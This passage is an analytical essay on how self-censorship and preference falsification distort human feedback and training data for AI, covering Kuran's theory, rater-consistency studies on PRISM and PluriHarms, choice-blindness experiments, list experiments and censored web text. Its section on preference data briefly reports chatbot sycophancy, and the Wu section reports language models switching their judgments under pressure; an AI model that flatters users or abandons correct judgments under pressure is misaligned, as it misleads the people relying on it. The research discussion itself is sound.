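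Silence does less damage here, and it also leaves a visible gap. A developer who knows that 100 people saw the question can count 30 blanks and work out that A's true support is between 40% and 70%. The developer can't tell why people skipped the question, but can see that answers are missing. When people falsify their answers instead, the developer sees 100 complete answers and no sign of a problem. An interface without a skip button also hides the gap, because people who would have stayed silent must pick something.

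### Why people falsify

The economist Timur Kuran developed the best-known theory of preference falsification. In *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987), he modelled people who decide which policy to support in public by weighing their private preferences, the pressure from others and the value they place on their own integrity. His 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* describes three payoffs, which Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, define as follows:

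- Intrinsic utility is what a person gains from the outcome itself, regardless of what others think of her preference.
- Reputational utility is what she gains or loses from other people's responses to the preference she shows.
- Expressive utility is what she gains from stating her true preference, if she would rather be sincere.

*Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) gives an example on a scale from 0 to 100. A person's real opinion is 30, so declaring 30 gives her the most intrinsic utility (from the outcome) and expressive utility (from being honest), but declaring 70 would be best for her reputation. She declares 30 if she cares little about her reputation. She declares 70 if she thinks she can't affect the outcome and cares little about honesty. If all three payoffs matter to her, she probably declares something in between.

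In a large group, intrinsic utility drops out of the decision. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, argues that one person's influence on the political outcome is negligible, so she takes the outcome as given and maximises

$$V(y\mid x)=R(y)+N(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is her private preference and $y$ the preference she states in public. $R$ is her reputational utility, which rises with the share of people who publicly take the same side. $N$ is the utility of integrity, which falls as $y$ moves away from $x$.

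The same reasoning applies to a rater who supplies a few of the many thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model. Her answers have little effect on the model, but her supervisor may see them. The reasoning applies less to someone training her own assistant, because she experiences the results of each false report herself.

A stance that most people reject can look popular. Suppose 100 colleagues rate a chatbot's habit of refusing to discuss a contested topic, and everyone can see who gave which rating. Privately, 70 object and 30 approve. To each colleague, being known for a view is worth 10 times the fraction of the group that publicly holds it. Twenty of the objectors value honesty at 9, another 25 at 7 and the last 25 at 4, while each approver values it at 5.

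If everyone expects unanimous approval, approving is worth 10 to an objector and objecting is worth 9 at most. All 70 objectors therefore approve, and a habit that 70% of the group dislike gets 100% support. Now suppose some event convinces people that 10% of the group will object. Objecting is now worth 1 + 9 = 10 to the 20 keenest objectors, against 9 for approving, so they object. With 20 people objecting, objecting is worth 2 + 7 = 9 to the next group, against 8 for approving, so they object too. With 45 objecting, it is worth 8.5 to the last group, against 5.5 for approving, and they also object. The 30 approvers don't switch, because honesty makes approving worth 8 to them, against 7 for objecting. Public support has fallen from 100% to 30%, although nobody's private preference has changed.

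Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. In Kuran's model, private opinion can turn against a government without any change in what people say, until a small event sets off a rapid shift. An AI that learned from public statements would make the same mistake as the CIA. It would see steady approval followed by a sudden reversal and conclude that people's preferences had changed just as suddenly.

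Watching what people do instead of asking them has the same problem. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), Kuran criticises the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from their actions. A man who joins a riot against the government shows that he would rather riot than not, but he may not want a change of government. He may have joined only because he thought it dangerous to stay out.

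Ross and Wang distinguish preference falsification from pluralistic ignorance, a mistaken belief about how other people behave. A student might take more risks than she would like because she overestimates how many risks other students take. Accurate statistics could correct her behaviour directly, but they would change a falsifier's behaviour only if they changed the reaction the falsifier expected from others. The two can reinforce each other, as they do among the colleagues, where each objector goes along partly because she doesn't know there are 69 others.

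### False reasons

People who falsify a preference often have to falsify their reasons too, since an opinion without a reason is hard to believe. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification. If a rater picks answer A to look good and then has to explain her choice, she will write arguments for A and leave out what she knows against it. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* describes interviews in which university students admitted to misrepresenting their views in classwork to match their professors'.

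Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a poor test for falsification, and may only add false arguments to the false ratings. Those arguments can also outlast the people who made them. *Private Truths, Public Lies*, legal scholar Cass Sunstein's New Republic review of the book of the same name, explains how a thought that people can't voice without seeming immoral may disappear from public discussion, so that later generations never consider it. Some people also bring their private preferences into line with their public ones, because holding an unpopular belief is uncomfortable, and their reports are then no longer false. Even an AI that perfectly corrected every rating would still learn from text in which some arguments are missing.

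### Other kinds of faulty report

The table compares self-censorship with five other reasons a report may differ from a settled private preference. It shows what a developer would see after asking the same person again, averaging over many people, or rewording the question.

| Kind of report | Asking again | Averaging | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | Answers scatter around her preference | Errors mostly cancel | Little change |
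| Non-attitude | Answers scatter widely | Gives a figure that represents no opinion | Answers scatter widely |
| Constructed preference | Stable only if the context stays the same | Depends on the wording | Answers shift |
| Strategic misreport | Stable | Moves towards the exaggerated answers | Little change |
| Tact that both sides understand | Stable | Too favourable if the AI takes it literally | A more specific question may get a franker answer |
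| Self-censorship | Stable while the audience is the same | Moves towards the safe answer | Little change if the safe answer is still obvious |

The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry formulas allow for ordinary errors, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. In a single report, self-censorship can look like one of these errors. Rasmusen recounts Solomon Asch's experiment, in which people had to say which lines were of equal length. The answer was obvious, but 32% of the subjects gave the wrong answer after the experimenter's confederates had given it first. These errors all point in the same direction, unlike accidental ones.

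A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the idea to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on several issues, people's answers to the same question asked months apart were only weakly related. People answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answering to avoid looking ignorant is also self-censorship, because the person is hiding their lack of an opinion. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results dramatically.

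Other people form a preference only when someone asks. They may accept a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate and reject the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. A self-censor's answer may also depend on context, but what matters is who will find out what she said.

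Strategic misreporting means giving false feedback to change the outcome. Rasmusen points out that people who want to influence a decision may exaggerate their views even when extremism harms their reputation. Suppose a developer sets a chatbot's level of caution to the average of ten ratings. Nine people say 50, and the tenth wants 46. If she answers honestly, the average is 49.6, but if she says 10, it is exactly 46. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human gained nothing by lying because the robot served only her. When many people train one model, a person can gain by lying. A secret ballot would remove the tenth rater's reason to self-censor but not her reason to exaggerate, so exaggeration needs other remedies.

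Tact does no harm when speaker and listener both know what the polite phrases mean. Suppose 90% of guests who enjoyed a dinner call it "delicious" and 10% call it "very nice", while 20% of those who disliked it say "delicious" and 80% say "very nice". A guest who disliked the dinner is then eight times as likely to say "very nice" as one who enjoyed it. A host who knows this would treat "very nice" as evidence of dislike, and so would an AI with the right reporting model. An AI that took the words literally would count it as praise. If every guest says "delicious" whether or not they enjoyed the dinner, nobody is misled, but the word carries no information about the food.

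A rater who consistently censors herself passes every consistency test, because she gives the safe answer today and next month, whichever option comes first, and in any wording that leaves the safe answer recognisable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to raters who contradict themselves. This is sensible for non-attitudes, but it can give self-censored answers more influence. Suppose the 30 falsifiers among the 100 raters are perfectly consistent and get a weight of 1, while the 70 honest raters are slightly inconsistent and get 0.8. A's lead then grows from 0.85 to about 0.95, although most of the raters privately prefer B.

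Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar blind spot. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" looks reliable, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and comparisons between groups to find such differences. An interview could expose a misunderstood word, but a rater who censors her ratings may have the same reason to hide her view from the interviewer.

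### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a 100-point scale. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In an appendix, they used a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and found a rate of 55%.

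They then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges with the same model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification depends on the researchers' own judgment of which exchanges people could plausibly have preferences about.

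PluriHarms compared seven pairs of requests. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. One rater gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. In the other four pairs, one request seemed clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of the ratings put it at least 15 points below the milder one.

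The most consequential result is that inconsistent raters gave lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated harm 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers also simulated panels of five, to imitate the small groups common in RLHF. Panels of only consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from the whole pool on 17 requests, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so on 11.

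This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the consistent raters are right. Requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so a careful rater's scores should vary too. A rater who marks everything about a sensitive theme as very harmful, to avoid seeming lax, would give high scores with little variation, so filtering would keep her. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the resulting reward model. They also found that age, politics and other traits explain almost none of the inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

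The analysis compares ratings across time and wording but not across audiences, so it does not estimate self-censorship. A dataset could have no contradictions and still consist largely of safe answers.

### Swapped choices and false labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested raters for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been replaced. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged, and 39 of the 50 people challenged none.

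The explanations suggest that the raters were less blind than this figure implies. In 42 cases (21%) they praised features of the swapped-in answer, but in 69 (34.5%) their reasons fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so part of their first preference had survived. The other 71 explanations were too vague to match to either answer. The swap was also hard to spot because the page showed one answer at a time, without a label.

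Some of the silence may have been self-censorship. Nine people never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and chosen not to object, or they may have worked it out later. Wu cites earlier research against the idea that people were just playing along, and notes that a developer would receive the same false label either way. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the label, because a person who noticed still has a preference to recover. The experiment didn't vary who would see the answers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

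Replacing the human raters with AI raters didn't solve the problem. Wu tested fifteen older language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. When the experimenter calmly misstated a model's choice, nine of the models almost never accepted the error. When the experimenter stated the choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better, the typical model switched in about 91% of trials.

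In a separate experiment, Wu tested how false labels affect reward models by flipping a random share of the labels on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF and training two small reward models on the result. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved at 16.3% false labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger. The damage barely showed in accuracy, the usual test, which measures how often the reward model agrees with human choices. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels flipped, using a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, although the reward model's scores kept rising.

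These thresholds don't carry over to self-censorship, because random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. If 60% of raters prefer B and 30% of labels flip at random, B still gets 54% of the labels. If the same number of false labels all come from people who prefer B, its share falls to 30%. If this happens only on one sensitive topic that makes up 2% of the comparisons, 0.6% of the labels in the whole dataset are false. That is far below either threshold, but the reward model learns the wrong preference on that topic.

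Wu's last variation comes closer to this. Flipping the 30% of labels with the smallest difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest difference did much less harm. In Kuran's model, people with mild preferences are the first to misrepresent them, because they lose the least by doing so. If raters behave the same way, their false labels will fall mostly on close comparisons, where they do the most damage.

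### Hard cases

Suppose a rater labels an answer harmful because her guidelines require it, though she thinks it harmless. If she was asked whether the answer breaks the guidelines, her label is accurate, and she would give the same one if nobody were checking. The developer's only mistake would be to treat the label as evidence of her own values. If she was asked for her own opinion and follows the guidelines because a reviewer might reject her work, she is falsifying her preference. The label is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell them apart without a record of what she was asked and who would see her response.

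People can also follow others without censoring themselves. Rasmusen describes a group in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement. They would make the same choice in a secret ballot. Their reports are sincere, but an AI that treated them as independent opinions would count one person's view several times.

A user can also hide things from a chatbot for different reasons. If she asks about her own symptoms "for a friend" because the company's staff might read the conversation, she is self-censoring. If she claims to be a nurse so that the chatbot will answer, she is misreporting strategically. A guarantee that no person would ever see the conversation could lead her to say that the symptoms are her own, but she would still have a reason to claim to be a nurse.

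Self-deception falls outside the definition. Someone who won't admit a wish even to herself would give the same answer with or without an audience, so comparing her public and private reports would not reveal the wish.

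## How much people hide in surveys, feedback and training data

The most reliable measurements of misreporting concern things people have done, because there is no outside record of what they privately prefer. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compare each person's survey answers with such a record, for example a register of who voted.

### Answers checked against records

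How far people's answers differ from the truth depends heavily on the topic. Some studies of business tax evasion, benefit fraud and cheating in experiments found that reported rates were less than half the true ones. In Uganda, 85% of businesses that had evaded tax denied it. In Norway, by contrast, 96% of respondents across five decades of election surveys gave answers about voting that matched official turnout records. Errors about education were also fairly small.

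Carelessness alone would produce mistakes in both directions. In these studies, people who had done something disreputable denied it far more often than innocent people confessed to it. For respectable behaviour such as voting or getting vaccinated, false claims were more common than false denials.

These rates show that a denial can be weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 40 of 100 firms evade tax, 34 of the 40 deny it, and no honest firm confesses. Then 34 of the 94 denials are false, so a denial should lower the estimated chance that a firm evades tax from 40% to only 36%, while a confession should raise it to 100%. An AI that treated every answer as truthful would be right about the six firms that confessed but would wrongly clear the other 34 evaders.

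Not all of this is self-censorship. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish fear of material consequences, such as a fine, from concern about one's image, whether in others' eyes or one's own. People can answer falsely to protect their self-image even when nobody else will see the answer. Checking an answer against a record can show that it is false, but not why the person gave it.

Researchers can learn more about why people give false answers by changing the audience. In an experiment described by Bursztyn and colleagues, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form during Norway's 2019 local elections. By phone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. In each group, 0.3% falsely said they hadn't voted. Talking to a person therefore seems to account for about a third of the false claims of voting made by phone. The rest may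 come from faulty memory, self-image, or distrust of the web form.

### What list experiments find

Attitudes are harder to check. List experiments address this by asking people only how many items on a list apply to them, with the sensitive item included for a random half of the sample. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared the results of 264 such experiments, from 92 papers, with answers to direct questions.

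In the table, a positive number means that people claimed something more often when asked directly, and a negative number means less often. The numbers come from the article's results table, which *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* confirms where it disagrees with the article's text.

| Topic | Average bias (percentage points) | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
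| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Having voted | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 | −2 to 9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |
| Prejudice against gays and lesbians | −1 | −8 to 6 | 16 |
| All topics where researchers expected underreporting | −4 | −5 to −2 | 196 |
| All topics where researchers expected overreporting | +12 | 8 to 15 | 68 |

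Most of these averages are much smaller than the gaps for tax evasion. They are also smaller than the bias in the earlier example, where 30 of 100 raters falsified their answers. If 60 of 100 people prefer answer B, a bias of 4 points against it leaves B with 56 votes, and a bias of 12 points leaves it with 48. The average bias would therefore reverse some close comparisons but few lopsided ones.

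The bias on a particular question can differ widely from the average, though. For questions about support for authoritarian regimes, Blair and colleagues expect the true bias to fall between −14 and +42 points in 95% of cases, and the largest single estimate was +43. People who live under such a regime may fear prison, which is a stronger motive to hide their views than embarrassment in front of an interviewer.

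The low figures for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues, who suggest that either people report these attitudes honestly, at least on the narrow questions researchers have asked, or the list didn't make them feel safe enough to admit more. Opposite biases could also cancel out if some people hide a prejudice and others exaggerate it to fit in with their friends.

List experiments are also imprecise. A typical one would need 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. Blair and colleagues estimate that in 98 of the 264 experiments, a direct question would probably have been more accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that only two studies have checked list experiments against individual records, and in both the list was less accurate than the direct question. A finding of "no bias" from this method is therefore weak evidence that people are being candid.

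### The same questions in public and in private

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) varied whether students thought their peers might see their opinions. Students at the University of California, Santa Barbara rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with statements about Confederate statues, reparations for slavery, preferred pronouns and similar topics. Braghieri promised a randomly chosen group complete anonymity and hinted to the others that fellow students might see their answers and names.

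Answers in the public group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer to the end of the scale that students had rated as more acceptable on campus. If opinions follow a normal distribution, that shift would raise support for a position from 50% to about 59%. The increase of about 9 percentage points is in the same range as the larger averages from list experiments, which use a completely different method.

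The shift was larger among moderates and conservatives than among liberals. As a result, the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as wide in private as in public. An AI trained on the public answers would get the average opinion somewhat wrong and underestimate how much students disagree.

A distorted answer can still be informative. If every student added two points to her private rating, a listener who knew this could subtract them. But if only some students did, the listener couldn't tell whether a public 7 was a sincere 7 or an inflated 5. Braghieri therefore measured how well the answers predicted other facts about the students, such as their demographics and what they did when money was at stake. The measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It was 25% to 50% lower for the public answers. Orlando's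 *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, reports a loss of 30% to 50% in the published study, which covers a second campus, in San Diego.

Braghieri also tested whether other students allow for the distortion. When they saw the public answers and were paid for accuracy, they forecast the average private answers fairly well. They were worse at guessing who was changing their answers in public. Most didn't realise that political ideology was the main factor, and the most common guess, that white and male students shifted more than others, was wrong. They also greatly overestimated how much agreement with certain statements revealed about a speaker's politics.

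Orlando reports that in the published version, students tended to take public statements at face value unless the researchers made the role of social image explicit. Braghieri (2024) calls this partial naivety. The two results are compatible, because someone asked to forecast private answers from public ones can already infer that they may differ. The people who design an AI's reporting model are also an audience, and they might similarly estimate the average distortion correctly but misjudge which groups it comes from.

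Braghieri's private answers are only a benchmark, since a promise of anonymity doesn't make everyone candid. Bursztyn and colleagues give good reasons to doubt such promises. Worker IDs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which many researchers use to recruit participants, looked anonymous but could reveal who someone was. Postcode, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans.

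### People who know they are training an AI

The studies described so far concern people answering other people's questions. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people act differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

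Each participant responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Offers of $1 to $3 counted as unfair. In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The first group accepted fewer unfair offers. The test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The groups didn't differ on fair offers, and whether a person or an AI made the proposal had no detectable effect.

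People training an AI for themselves may have rejected unfair offers to get better offers later. To test this, the second experiment added a group of 107 people whose AI would only face others. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more of these offers than a control group of 101, with differences of about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. They also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

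Rejecting offers cost people a little money. Each participant got 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 risked 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants returned for a second session, where the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier still rejected more unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer can't learn how a rater would normally behave by telling her that training is over and asking her again.

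None of this is clearly self-censorship. A participant may have been teaching the AI, like the person in the paperclip example who made a staple so that the robot would draw the right conclusion. Or she may have sincerely cared how an AI would treat people, which isn't at stake when she is only deciding whether to take $2. In either case she has no private view to hide. Her choices show what she wants from the AI when they are used to train it, and what she will accept for herself when they aren't. An AI would make a mistake only if it confused these two preferences.

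Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested whether this teaching is calculated. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would later respond to proposals from them or from other participants. A selfish person training an AI to respond to her own proposals should accept unfair offers, because she would earn more now and teach the AI to accept her low offers later. The participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation, which counts against the idea that they were strategically pursuing their own interests. The finding doesn't show that they were thinking of the AI's future users. According to Washington University in St. Louis, Kool raised a similar doubt about the 2024 experiments, saying that participants may have been "taking the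 easy way out" by following a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

Participants in the 2023 experiments may also have hidden their real preferences. The screen showed a picture of a webcam in the training conditions, but not in the control condition, to remind people that an AI was learning from them. A webcam suggests being watched as well as being copied, so some participants may have wanted to look fair. An experiment could separate the effects of being watched and being copied by varying independently whether an AI would learn from the choices and whether any person would see them.

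### Raters who know someone is checking

No published study seems to have directly measured self-censorship among RLHF raters. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how inconsistent raters are rather than how much they self-censor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing such data, calls it "plausible and testable" that raters' working conditions distort their judgements. It notes that most raters are paid annotators in managed production systems, often crowdworkers or contractors, who share many of these conditions.

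Shared conditions can correlate raters' errors even if the raters never talk to each other. If the errors of 100 raters have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average rating is about as precise as that of nine independent raters, and adding more raters hardly helps.

The closest experimental evidence on the effect of being watched comes from *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025). Participants did a task with advice from an AI, and their pay depended only on how well they did. Some were told that a member of the research team would review how they had used the AI. When the advice differed from their first answer, the control group followed it 79% of the time, and the group under review followed it 6.9 percentage points less often. The group under review also got more answers wrong. The experiment was small, with 110 people in each condition, and it concerned looking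 dependent on a machine, not holding an unpopular opinion. But it shows that people doing paid online work will give worse answers to protect their image, even when the reviewer has no power over their pay.

Existing preference data can show whether raters' choices vary with how developers collect them. Chatbots tend to agree with users when they shouldn't, which is called sycophancy, and a common explanation is that human raters reward agreement. Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model score how strongly each answer in three datasets endorsed the user's claims, then checked whether raters had preferred the more agreeable answers.

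The preference for more agreeable answers was weak overall. In HH-RLHF, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. In the remaining cases the two were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

The datasets differed much more when users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, which is where agreement does the most harm. In these cases, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so raters there slightly preferred the answer that agreed less. As the stakes rose from low to high, the overall gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

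Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of this to how each dataset was collected. Chatbot Arena records votes by users comparing answers on an open website. HH-RLHF paid crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a project on diverse values, which may have encouraged them to judge answers by their principles. This is an interpretation, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that produced the answers.

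Self-censorship could be part of the explanation. An annotator who knows that researchers are studying her values may avoid picking an answer that flatters someone who behaved badly, even if she would enjoy such an answer herself. But she may equally have thought harder about the question than a website visitor with nothing at stake. The results are consistent with both explanations, and the analysis measured agreement with users, not whether raters were candid. It does show that developers would get a noticeably different attitude to flattery depending on which of these datasets they trained on.

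### What people tell chatbots

An AI that learns from its own conversations might avoid some of these problems if people are more open with machines than with each other. Some evidence suggests they feel more open. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 people interviewed by an AI said they were more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) asked people about topics such as personal finances, crime and violence, and most said afterwards that they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a person. Most of the evidence shows equal comfort, though, and only six respondents in that survey's second wave and none in its first preferred the AI.

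Without a human listener, people feel less pressure to hide embarrassing truths, but they may also make less effort and feel less embarrassed about lying. Some participants in the first of these studies gave shallower answers because no person was listening. Treiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine rather than a person.

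People may even tell chatbots more than they meant to. *Disclose with Care* (2026) studied 188 people whom a chatbot interviewed about a sensitive topic and found that oversharing was common. Letting participants revise their transcripts with an AI's help reduced the identifying information they disclosed without lowering the quality of the data. The study compared ways of editing transcripts, so it doesn't show whether participants would have told a human interviewer less.

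Ordinary chatbot users have more to fear from a record of what they say than these volunteers do. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024) describes a man who asked a chatbot for help with getting a raise and then worried that it might contact his boss. The study's interviews suggest that users hold back when they feel monitored. But there seems to be no experiment that randomly assigns people to be told that a company will or won't log and read their chats, and then measures what they leave out. Bursztyn and colleagues consider it unclear whether AI-led interviews weaken or strengthen the pressure to give acceptable answers.

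### Text written under censorship

Language models learn from vast amounts of text before anyone rates their answers. Some of this text comes from places where stating a private opinion is dangerous, and the list experiments suggest that people there overstate their support for the government.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on training a language model, explains why its developers filtered Russian-language web pages. They argue that on some topics these pages mostly reflect a single state-endorsed view because the law suppresses the alternatives, not because Russians agree. Propaganda adds to the imbalance. One network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers.

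State media can make up a large part of a model's training data in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state media articles in FineWeb, a public collection of web pages for training language models. In several of these languages, state media was a substantial share of all the web data, reaching 17.8% for Uyghur.

These figures measure what governments publish, not what citizens withhold. An article in a state newspaper may be sincere, and a private blog without propaganda may still avoid every dangerous subject. Developers can count and remove such state articles, as the TildeOpen team tried to do, but filtering does not recover opinions that people never wrote down. To estimate how many are missing, researchers would need evidence from outside the text, such as surveys that people in those countries trust enough to answer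 honestly.

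## When private preferences cannot be inferred from censored reports

Suppose 40% of a large group publicly support a policy. Some private supporters may say they oppose it, but no opponents pretend to support it. Private support is then 40% if no supporters hide their view, 60% if a third do, and 80% if half do. All three explanations fit the public figure equally well.

More reports of the same kind don't help an AI choose between three explanations if each gives the next report a 40% chance of being supportive. If the AI starts with prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, Bayes' rule multiplies all three by the same number after each report, and rescaling returns them to where they started. After ten million reports, the AI still gives a probability of 50% to the explanation in which most people oppose the policy. Its average estimate of private support is 54%, and a different prior would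 have produced a different figure.

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible answer. Private support isn't identifiable from public reports in this case, so the AI will stay uncertain about it however many reports it collects. It is still better off than the AI in the earlier example, which took every comparison at face value and became confident of the wrong answer.

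### Hiding and pretending

Let $p$ be the share of people who privately support the policy, $h$ the share of supporters who hide, and $f$ the share of opponents who pretend to support it. Public support $y$ comes from honest supporters and pretending opponents:

$$y=p(1-h)+(1-p)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{y-f}{1-h-f}.$$

With $y=0.4$ and no limits on $h$ and $f$, private support could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. It is 0% if everyone is an opponent and 40% of them pretend to be supporters, and 100% if everyone is a supporter and 60% of them hide it.

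Even rough limits on misreporting greatly narrow the possible range of private support. If at most 10% of each side misreports, private support must be between 33% and 44%. An AI that only needs to know which side has the majority needs less information. As long as $h+f$ is below 1, most people privately support the policy exactly when $h-f>1-2y$. In the example, private supporters are a majority only if the share of supporters who hide exceeds the share of opponents who pretend by more than 20 percentage points.

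If $h+f=1$, the formula fails. Suppose 60% of supporters hide their support and 40% of opponents pretend to support the policy. Supporters and opponents then have the same 40% chance of saying they support it, so public support is 40% whatever people privately think. No learning method can infer the preferences from these reports, even if the AI knows $h$ and $f$ exactly, because the reports no longer depend on the preferences.

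Reports are also nearly useless when $h+f$ is close to 1, because dividing by $1-h-f$ magnifies the sampling error. At $h=0.5$ and $f=0.45$ the error grows 20-fold, so the AI needs 400 times as many reports for the same precision. The formula works well when $h+f$ is well below 1 and the AI knows both numbers. Some survey designers set both rates by having people answer partly at random, which is called randomised response.

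If $h+f$ is greater than 1, supporters are less likely than opponents to say that they support the policy. An AI that knew this could treat reported support as evidence of opposition, and reported opposition as evidence of support. An AI that didn't know this would face another ambiguity, because a group in which 40% support the policy and everyone is honest produces the same reports as a group in which 60% support it and everyone lies.

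### When everyone gives the safe answer

Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how concern for reputation can lead to $h+f=1$. His example is a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against it, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about avoiding this, she recommends the policy. The policy maker then has no reason to believe such a recommendation, even when it is sincere.

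In Morris's model, the adviser's evidence is informative but sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right three times in four, unbiased advisers always report it honestly, and biased advisers always oppose the policy. The policy maker starts out thinking the adviser is equally likely to be biased or unbiased. If she opposes the policy and turns out to be right, the policy maker's probability that she is unbiased falls from 50% to 43%. If she turns out to be wrong, it falls to 20%. If she recommends the policy, it rises to 100% whether or not she is right. Opposing the policy hurts her reputation even when she is right because biased advisers oppose it more often than unbiased ones do.

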